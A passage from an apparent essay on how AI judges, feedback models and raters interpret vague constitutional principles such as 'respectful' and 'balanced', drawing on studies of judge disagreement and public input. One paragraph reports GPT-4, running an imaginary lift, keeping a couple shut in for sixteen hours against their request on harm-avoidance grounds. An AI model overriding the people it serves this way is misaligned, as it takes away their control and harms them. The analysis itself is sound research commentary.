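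It is less clear that the judges had different ideas of equality. They may have disagreed about whether a reply complies when it doesn't mention equality, such as one that fixes someone's spreadsheet. This explanation fits the finding that one of the five judges hardly changed its verdicts when the researchers told it to apply the rule in twelve different ways, some strict and some generous. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most replies don't mention torture either, and under the rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, the judges disagreed in only 24 per cent of conversations.

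The rule closest to the public's, "Your response must be thoughtful, respectful, and cordial", had an average entropy of 0.38. This means that at least one judge dissented in between 40 and 53 per cent of conversations, depending on how many of the splits were three to two. Researchers had not chosen most of these conversations to provoke disagreement, so this is some evidence that "respectful" can divide judges over ordinary requests too. However, the judges were language models, and they may have disagreed over "thoughtful" instead.

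The test also differs from training because the five judges said whether a single reply complied, while a feedback model compares two replies. Differences in the threshold for compliance matter less in a comparison, so the disagreement in training could be smaller than these figures suggest, at least when one reply is plainly better.

Even so, the results are good evidence that a developer has *interpretive power*. If it replaces one feedback model with another, it may get a different chatbot from the same constitution. The results don't show that the new model's judgments are correct by definition.

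### What a judge does without instructions

In one example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A previous passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut them in, on the grounds that this did less harm than letting them out. The published transcript ends sixteen hours later, with the doors still closed and one of the couple crying.

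Asimov's rule doesn't specify how to weigh imprisonment against infection, so GPT-4 had to decide. To find out whether judges fill such gaps in a particular way, the researchers adapted twelve interpretive strategies from the principles lawyers use to read statutes. Under the "narrow" strategy, a judge keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words and doesn't speculate about their purpose. Under the "broad" one, a judge serves the rule's purpose, even if that means departing from the text. Other strategies include treating a list as complete and assuming that every word adds to the meaning.

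For conversations where the narrow and broad strategies produced opposite verdicts, the researchers then checked which verdict each judge gave without any instruction. On average, all five judges leaned towards the broad one, some more than others. The lean also depended on the rule. For example, most judges read the rule against offending non-Western traditions narrowly and the rule about minimising existential risks broadly.

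A broad reading in this sense can prohibit less than a literal one. A judge that applies the rule against scary responses according to its purpose might allow a ghost story that a literal judge would reject.

But a judge can't follow a purpose without knowing what it was, and the people who voted for "AI should be respectful" gave no reasons. A feedback model that reads the principle broadly relies on a guess about why they wanted respect, and that guess becomes part of the training signal. The company can't avoid this by leaving interpretive instructions out of the prompt, because the model will still interpret the principle in some default way.

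### Getting the judges to agree

He and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the disagreement. One was to give all five judges the same interpretive strategy. The average entropy for the five most disputed rules changed as follows.

| Rule | No instruction | Most helpful instruction | Least helpful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (treat lists as complete) | 0.79 (keep to the plain words) |
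| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (assume every word adds something) | 0.71 (three strategies tied) |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (treat lists as complete) | 0.67 (add nothing to the text) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (follow the purpose, or reconcile the parts) | 0.55 (treat lists as complete) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (reconcile the parts) | 0.57 (read repeated terms the same way) |

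The instructions usually helped, but no single one was best for every rule. The instruction to treat lists as complete helped most with the rule about human control and least with the one about assumptions. An instruction can also settle some disputes while starting others. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve instructions removed more disagreement than it created by dividing judges who had been unanimous.

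The other repair was to rewrite the rules. A small language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected ones that reduced disagreement. This time the interpreter was a single model using the twelve strategies in turn, rather than five different models. On 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 for the rule about torture, from 0.345 to 0.096 for one about privacy and other rights, and from 0.413 to 0.033 for one about threats to humanity.

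The interpreters may agree more on the new rules because those rules require less. The original rule on torture required a reply to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new one requires only that a reply not "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but it is debatable whether it satisfies the old one. Similarly, a duty to "respect" everyone's privacy became a duty not to "infringe" it.

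The same treatment might turn "AI should be respectful" into "AI must not insult people". Nearly every voter could accept that, and judges would probably apply it consistently. But it keeps only the shared core of the original and doesn't help with the choice between the frank reply and the gentle one.

The rule about threats to humanity changed in another way, from requiring a reply to "minimize" them to requiring it to "prioritize actions that reduce" them. The new version no longer demands the lowest possible level of threat, much like changing "most respectful" to "respectful".

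He and colleagues asked seven people whether the rewritten rules kept their original meaning, and a majority approved each of the five wordings the researchers had selected. Some of the rejected wordings were much worse. One method turned the rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a demand that every reply include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges would presumably agree easily on whether a reply contains a song, but six of the seven people thought this wording changed the rule's meaning significantly, and the other was unsure.

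The researchers accept that judges can interpret a rule consistently without following what the rulemaker intended. For "balanced", a developer could get almost perfect agreement by instructing every judge to count the words on each side. The judges would then prefer the answer that gives half its space to the claim that vaccines cause autism, as bloc E does in the invented electorate. If the real voters all belonged to bloc V and wanted space to follow the evidence, the judges would agree on a reading that no voter held.

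Asking people for a general impression of whether a rule has changed is a fairly weak safeguard. Dong and colleagues built a more probing tool that generates test cases. They ask a language model for short, realistic scenarios that comply with one version of a policy and violate another. Given the two rules about torture, the model might produce a neutral history of the rack. A person who sees that example can say whether she wanted the chatbot to condemn torture or only to avoid recommending it.

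### One rule at a time, or the whole list?

A developer also has to decide whether the judge sees one rule or all of them. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six newer judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They used 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec and 500 conversations, and ran each test five times. When a judge saw the whole list instead of a single rule, its verdicts on whether replies broke a rule shifted significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the judge. Nearly all the shifts made the judge more lenient.

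In one conversation, a user asked whether it was safe to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep. The chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but flagged none when given all 57 rules.

The researchers assume that breaking one rule counts as breaking the whole list. They call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the list differs from what its verdicts on the individual rules imply. The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent when it had all 57.

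We should expect some of that growth, because a longer list offers more chances for a stray verdict. Suppose a judge wrongly found violations of 2 per cent of rules when given them one at a time, but made no such mistakes when given the whole list. With 57 rules and independent mistakes, its verdicts would conflict in about 68 per cent of conversations. The shifts on individual rules are better evidence that the list affects how judges interpret them.

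Leniency isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Two of the rules with large shifts were "Be warm" and "Be concise and conversational", and someone who has read both may reasonably forgive a short reply for lacking warmth. Lawyers are also supposed to read a statute as a whole. Liao and colleagues accept this, but they object that the judge makes these adjustments implicitly and may soften rules that the developer meant to be absolute. All six judges became more lenient about a rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives it wasn't given.

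They reduced the problem by training one judge to make its verdict on the list match its separate verdicts, which cut its inconsistency from 71 to 38 per cent. They say that training it to make its separate verdicts match its verdict on the list would have been equally valid. A developer therefore has to decide which reading is right, because consistency alone doesn't settle it. Rewriting the list also helped. The two best rewritten versions stated which rules took priority and when exceptions applied, which at least lets readers see how the developer wants the rules to interact.

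Liao and colleagues compared each judge with itself, so their results don't show whether newer judges agree with one another more than the five older ones did.

### Would human raters be better?

If people compare the replies instead, the company still influences their judgements. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that, for one large dataset, it largely let paid raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. "Harmful" then means whatever those raters think it means. OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so the meaning leans towards what OpenAI's staff think.

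To see how people use this discretion, Buyl and colleagues took the 21 statements that the organisers of the 2023 vote had supplied to get participants started. For each statement, GPT-4o judged which of two replies fitted better, or that neither did. The researchers compared these judgements with choices that human raters had already made in two safety datasets. The statements conflicted over only about 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. But when the statements favoured the same reply, the human raters chose the other reply 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4 per cent of the time in the second dataset.

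The researchers call such choices arbitrary, which seems unfair to the raters, who hadn't received the 21 statements as instructions. The standard was also GPT-4o's own interpretation of the statements, so its choices naturally went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time. A rater who chose a frank reply because they thought it harmless would count as arbitrary if every relevant statement, as GPT-4o interpreted it, counted against that reply. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a perfect judge of each principle, and that many principles are too vague to apply without discretion. Their figures therefore combine carelessness with real differences in interpretation.

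Their experiments also suggest that a chatbot may not absorb the interpretation used to train it. They trained a small Llama chatbot using scoring models that had learned from the human choices. On Anthropic's dataset, the Llama-based scoring model went against the consensus 21.8 per cent of the time. The chatbot did so 66.1 per cent of the time before training and 67.3 per cent afterwards. The chatbot is now old, and the researchers measured which replies it picked as better, not what it wrote to users. Still, a developer can't assume that the finished chatbot will be respectful in the sense its raters had in mind.

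The developer has to test the chatbot, and somebody has to decide what counts as respectful in the test. If the developer marks the answers with the same feedback model used in training, a good score may show only that the chatbot has learned to give answers that model rates highly. Marks from a different judge, or from a group of people, could reveal disagreement with the feedback model, but they wouldn't show which was right.

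### Explaining the words

Developers can reduce the judge's freedom by writing more. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, described its approach in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself, not the company. The document mostly asks Claude to weigh considerations sensibly, and it tries to explain each request. Carlsmith thinks strict rules often make a model behave worse because they capture human common sense badly. He says models already know what our words mean, so a constitution can rely on that knowledge.

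He is probably right about most conversations. But people disagree about which reply to a hopeless business plan is respectful, and a model that learns how they use the word will learn that disagreement too, without learning which side to take. The reasons for valuing respect may help more. If Anthropic wrote in a constitution that respect matters because adults are entitled to the truth about their own affairs, a judge would have some basis for preferring the frank reply. However, those reasons would be Anthropic's, and some people who voted for respect might reject them.

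The longer documents also show how differently two companies can understand the same value word. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Model Spec allows some white lies, while Claude's constitution forbids nearly all of them. Suppose the public had voted that "AI should be honest", and a user asks a chatbot whether her rather dull wedding speech is moving. If the chatbot says yes to be kind, it might be honest enough by one company's standard but not by the other's, and both companies could say they had followed the vote.

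At least anyone who reads the documents can find this difference and complain about it, which is much harder with a bias in a feedback model. But the documents don't settle every case, and McMullan and Frazier note that disputes about how to read them don't go to an independent judge. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) argues that a constitution has "settled little" if it lists good values but leaves every hard case to undisclosed procedures. That is a bit too harsh, because such a list can still rule out the sneering reply, but it is fair about the choice between the frank reply and the gentle one.

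Courts leave a better record of how they resolve hard cases. As Caputo describes it, a judge gives reasons that later judges can use. A feedback model's choice between two replies may leave only a label marking the one it chose. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar danger in court, using the example of Judge Newsom, who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. The model's answer can look like a report of fact even though it gives one contested reading and omits the others.

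In training, a label that ranks a frank reply above a sneering one looks the same as a label that ranks a gentle reply above a frank one, although the principle may settle only the first comparison. A developer could track the difference by having several judges compare each pair and recording how they split. A three-to-two split wouldn't prove that the principle is indeterminate for that pair, but it would give the developer a reason to examine the comparison before claiming that the public had already decided it.

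## Can a public be asked in a way that settles more of the meaning?

A company could show people the replies to the hopeless business plan and ask which one they would call respectful. The organisers of the 2023 vote didn't do that. When He and colleagues rewrote the rules to get AI judges to agree more, they didn't ask the public which reading it wanted either. Other researchers have asked people to judge cases, rate criteria or give reasons, all of which can reveal more than a click on "Agree".

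In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked whether everyone who upvoted a comment in the 2023 vote, such as "The AI should be fun", held the same value. To get something more definite, they had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion.

They followed the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating a value as a criterion that people use in making choices and care about for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend, whether the place is open matters only for practical reasons, but whether it is quiet enough for an intimate talk reflects something you value. The interviews produced *values cards* that list such criteria. Someone who might otherwise have said "tradition" could end up with a card about helping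 the user find people with more wisdom and life experience.

Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which was wiser for a given prompt. The researchers recorded these judgements in a *moral graph*. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not been judged the wisest.

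A card is more specific than a word like "tradition", and the graph records which prompt each comparison was about. But "wiser" is a value word too. One participant may call a card wiser because it is kinder, and another because it would lead to better decisions. People can also agree that a result is fair without agreeing on what it requires. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to future work, so they didn't find out how a chatbot would apply the cards.

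### Judging cases

Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, expects that people who deliberate only about principles will reach vague agreement on concepts that sound good. He suggests adding cases. When a participant selects a principle such as "AI should be respectful", a language model would write examples of how it might apply in different circumstances, and she would mark those that match her understanding. For instance, she might accept a rude birthday speech the user had asked for and reject a sneer at a business plan.

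The organisers could then compare people who chose different principles. One participant may have voted for honesty and another for respect, but both may approve of the frank reply to the business plan. This would be an incompletely theorized agreement on an outcome, the kind Sunstein most admires. A developer could train a chatbot to give the frank reply without deciding whether honesty or respect was the better reason for it.

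In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo says organisers could add this step to the platform used in 2023. Approved applications would serve as precedents, much as decisions about bicycles and ambulances gradually make a rule about vehicles in a park more specific.

This is still a proposal, but a team at the University of Washington has built something similar. They collected cases, including questions from a Reddit forum for legal advice, and asked legal experts to compare possible chatbot responses. One case was about legal strategy for a mobile game company. The responses ranged from a warning that the request broke the content policy to a specific answer with facts. The experts also explained what details would change their preferences, such as learning that many of the users were minors. A language model then varied these details to create new versions of the cases, and members of the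 public judged responses to the new versions. When Caputo described the project, the team had not yet used the cases to train a model.

Caputo worries that a language model asked for examples will mostly produce typical ones. If participants see only friendly greetings and crude insults, they will agree about nearly everything, and the organisers may wrongly conclude that "respectful" has a clear meaning. Difficult examples can also mislead, because the organisers' choice of cases can determine which reading the public seems to hold.

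### Whoever picks the cases can pick the reading

In the invented electorate for "balanced", answers to any two of the three disputed cases distinguish the blocs. On vaccines and modified food, for example, bloc E chooses X both times, bloc V chooses Y both times, and bloc O chooses Y and then X. One could therefore ask the public about two cases, take the majority's answer to each, and adopt the reading that fits both answers.

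| Cases in the survey | Majority's answers | Reading that fits | That reading's choice in the omitted case | Majority's choice in the omitted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Y, X | O (public opinion) | Case 3: Y | X |
| 1 and 3 | Y, X | V (evidence) | Case 2: Y | X |
| 2 and 3 | X, X | E (equal space) | Case 1: X | Y |

The voters are the same in every row, but each survey supports a different reading. In each row, two thirds of the voters would also reject what that reading requires in the omitted case. An organiser who preferred equal space could ask about modified food and the tax question, truthfully report both majorities, and then train the chatbot to devote half of an answer to the claim that vaccines cause autism. An honest organiser might also leave vaccines out because the question seems too easy or makes people angry.

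Asking about all three cases doesn't help choose a reading, because the majority's answers then fit none of the readings. Keeping each person's answers together is better, since the organisers would then see three equal blocs instead of a public that seems to believe in O. They could also draw cases at random from real conversations, which would stop them from picking convenient ones, though the result would still depend on what users ask about.

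Even one person's answers can be misleading. The voter in bloc V who has read an alarming article about modified food chooses Y on vaccines and X on food, as bloc O does. Organisers who recorded only her choices would put her in the wrong bloc, but they could find the mistake by asking for her reasons.

### When is a new case like an old one?

No matter how many cases the public judges, users will soon bring the chatbot new ones. Suppose the public has approved the frank reply to the business plan, and a user now shows the chatbot a hopeless novel. Both users have put a lot of work into something bad, but the user with the business plan may lose her savings, while the novelist will lose only time.

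In *Analogical Reasoning*, Sunstein (2021) breaks this kind of reasoning into five steps. A lawyer notes the features of an old case, notes which of them a new case shares, and recalls how the law treated the old one. She then finds a principle that explains that treatment and applies it to the new case. Sunstein considers finding the principle the crucial and hardest step. The frank reply isn't a precedent for the novel if it was right because the user stood to lose money, but it may well be if it was right because she had asked for an opinion.

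A serious objection is that everything resembles everything else in countless ways, so a judge who compares cases needs a standard for which similarities matter, and can't get it from the cases themselves. Hart's example, which Caputo recounts, is a father who takes off his hat in church to teach his son how to behave. The boy still has to work out which parts of his father's behavior to copy. Dworkin thought that people interpret such a practice by asking what value it serves, such as courtesy. If he is right, we can't learn what respect is from precedents about respect, because we need to know what it is before we can use them.

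*Bad Beginnings*, which disputes Sunstein's view, calls analogical reasoning in law a fantasy. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, are less dismissive. They think analogies start with a perception of similarity that depends on a person's knowledge, training and experience. Lawyers share much of their training, which may help explain how they can reason by analogy, but voters have no common training in how a chatbot should behave.

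People may also see the similarities that suit them. *Flexible Legal Similarity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a report of two experiments in which students read about a discrimination dispute and an earlier case cited as a precedent. They were more likely to find the earlier case analogous if its outcome supported their policy views, and legal training did not appear to reduce the effect. A developer that would rather sell a gentle chatbot might likewise judge that novels are not similar to business plans.

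Sunstein replies to the objection that general theories are too inflexible to balance everything at stake, and that they constrain judges less than precedents do. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation. Holmes did use an analogy, but Sunstein thinks he went wrong by relying on a very general principle of public welfare without testing it against narrower principles that could explain the same precedents. Sunstein thinks people should start with their convictions about particular cases and adjust their modest principles until the cases fit together. He adds that incompletely theorized agreements often make the hardest step manageable. Two people can agree that the novelist and the user with the business plan both asked for an honest opinion, and that this is what matters, without sharing a theory of respect.

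In later work he conceded that this doesn't fully solve the problem and that some theory is necessary. His answer still seems good enough for many cases. The objection shows that a list of verdicts doesn't by itself determine how to decide new cases, but organisers can ask people which similarities matter as well as which reply they prefer.

A language model could also suggest principles for people to consider. Sunstein (2001) argued in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* that computers couldn't identify the principle that links two cases, but he was writing about the technology of the time. Today's models can easily propose such principles. Someone would still have to ask the voters whether they accept them.

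### Comparing people's choices with a rulebook

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a large exercise of this kind. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt they ranked four responses, explained their choices and rated some criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and the researchers looked at where the people and the model differed.

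The people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposals. They called a proposal a *clarification* if what people wanted fitted the Spec's principles but the wording allowed another interpretation, and a *change of principle* if what people wanted conflicted with those principles.

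People who object when a "balanced" chatbot gives half its answer to the claim about autism may want a clearer explanation of balance, or they may want a principle other than balance. The 2023 vote couldn't distinguish between these two objections. Telling them apart requires already knowing what the principle meant. OpenAI's researchers could consult what they call the "gold-standard intended interpretation" during internal review. The public constitution has no equivalent, since nobody can ask the public what it originally intended and get a single answer.

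The results also depended on how GPT-5 Thinking, the model that ranked the responses, interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves a lot unspecified, that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read it, and that another model might have ranked the responses differently. The 80 per cent figure therefore partly measures whether people agree with GPT-5 Thinking about what the Spec requires.

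Participants never reviewed the Spec, and OpenAI states that it "did not directly validate" its final proposals with them. Its staff adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The staff had good reason to review the proposals, because someone who ranks four replies about politics isn't thinking about mass manipulation. But OpenAI accepts that it would have had to go back to participants and ask about a proposed rule and its effects to know whether the rule captured what they wanted.

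### What happens to people's reasons?

The participants in OpenAI's study had also said what a good response should do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. For each prompt, people rated six criteria from −10 (the chatbot should avoid this) to 10 (the chatbot should do this). They could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

The researchers released two sets of criteria. The full set has about 15 per prompt, including some that conflict. The core set usually has four per prompt, which language models and human reviewers selected because people had rated them highly and they didn't conflict with each other.

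The core set can lose the detail that distinguishes one reading from another. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In the full set, one criterion favours arguments on both sides, much as bloc E would. Another favours neutrality "unless there is overwhelming evidence", which is closer to bloc V. The core set keeps the arguments for and against but drops the exception. Omitting it may make little difference to an answer about basic income, but it would matter a great deal for vaccines.

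In another prompt, a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full set includes both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user, which is roughly the conflict between frankness and gentleness again. The core set leaves out both but keeps a request to challenge sexist stereotypes.

Hitzig and colleagues also turned the full set into scores. Each criterion that a response satisfies contributes

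mean rating × n^(1/4)

where n is the number of people who rated the criterion. They add up these contributions and divide by the highest achievable total. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes 10 × 1 = 10, so her criterion counts as much as the one that 16 people rated. And if eight people rate a criterion 10 and another eight rate it −10, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion nobody cares about. The individual ratings record a fierce disagreement, and the score hides it.

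In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75 per cent of comparisons. They may predict the average ranking better than they predict individual rankings because people want different things, though random errors in people's rankings would have a similar effect.

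*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses people's reasons to write a constitution, a method it calls Grounded Constitutional AI. It illustrates why choices alone aren't enough with the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking that language and asks for English. The other says it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. Someone preferred the second response and explained that the first was a little snarky and dismissive. Her choice alone might have suggested that she liked the extra detail in the second.

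This is very helpful for understanding respect, because it identifies what was wrong with a particular reply. But the next stages remove much of that information. A language model turns each reason into a general principle, under instructions not to mention the specific things discussed. The researchers group similar principles and have a model summarise each group, again without details of the context. They then score each principle by

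correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

A principle that correctly predicts people's choices in all nine comparisons where it is relevant scores 9/18, or 0.5. One that is right in 70 of 91 scores 70/100, or 0.7. The 9 added to each denominator is meant to exclude principles that hardly ever apply, but it also favours a broad principle over a narrow one that is more accurate.

Half of the finished constitution comes from a separate survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. A language model split their descriptions into principles, and this step could also leave out parts of what people wrote. In a published example, someone ends her description with "Always be respectful", but the resulting list omits it.

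The final ten principles include "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner" and one that calls for "balanced perspectives". These words are much the same as those in the 2023 vote, although the process began with a complaint about a snarky reply.

Of 51 people who compared the new constitution with one derived from choices alone, 41 preferred the new one for themselves. Another 50 people rated individual principles, and those from the new constitution averaged about 4 out of 5 for clarity. But nobody checked whether two people who found "respectful" clear would apply it in the same way. A voter who is sure that respect means frankness and a voter who is sure that it means gentleness would both find the word clear.

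### What would ratification add?

Bell and colleagues call their constitutions only candidates. They say developers should check them with the people affected, and they admit they have no method for ratifying one.

A ratification vote could present the final instruction with examples of how it would be applied, the reasons for those applications and the main objections. For the principle about respect, participants would see "Choose the response that is most respectful", the business plan, and the reply that a feedback model picks under that instruction. They could vote on the wording and each application separately, so that approving the wording wouldn't count as approving an application.

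If people saw the final wording, they could object to changes such as the superlative. Approving an application would exclude some readings. If the public had approved the frank reply, a developer couldn't plausibly say the public wanted gentleness in that case. Recording people's reasons would help with the hopeless novel, since they might say the frank reply was right because the user had asked for an opinion.

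Published dissent would show voters that others read the word differently, which many may not suspect. If they then left the remaining cases to the developer, they would at least know they were leaving something open. A voter who lost would also have an argument on record for the next vote.

Ratification could produce an agreement that the earlier vote lacked. Each bloc agrees with three of the majority's four answers about balance. If all three blocs saw the four answers together and accepted them as a compromise, they would agree on those outcomes. The chatbot couldn't use that agreement to work out how to answer a fifth question, because the blocs would still have no common reading of "balance".

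Asking more specific questions could destroy the agreement. If the blocs refused to compromise and the organisers required 72.3 per cent support for each application, as the 2023 vote did for statements, only case 4 would pass. Prothro and Grigg found a similar drop in agreement among real voters. But if Sunstein is right about particulars, people might agree on some applications more easily than on a principle. We don't know which would happen with the 2023 principles.

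Organisers who demanded agreement on every application might end up with no principle about respect. It would be better to keep the sentence, list the applications people approved, and say which cases remain in dispute.

This would also take a lot of work, since ten applications for each of the 75 principles would make 750 questions. If people cast as many votes as they did in 2023, each application would get only about 51, compared with 139 per statement in the original vote. With 51 votes, an estimate near the threshold would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and the margin would be larger within each opinion group. The organisers would need many more participants or a much shorter constitution.
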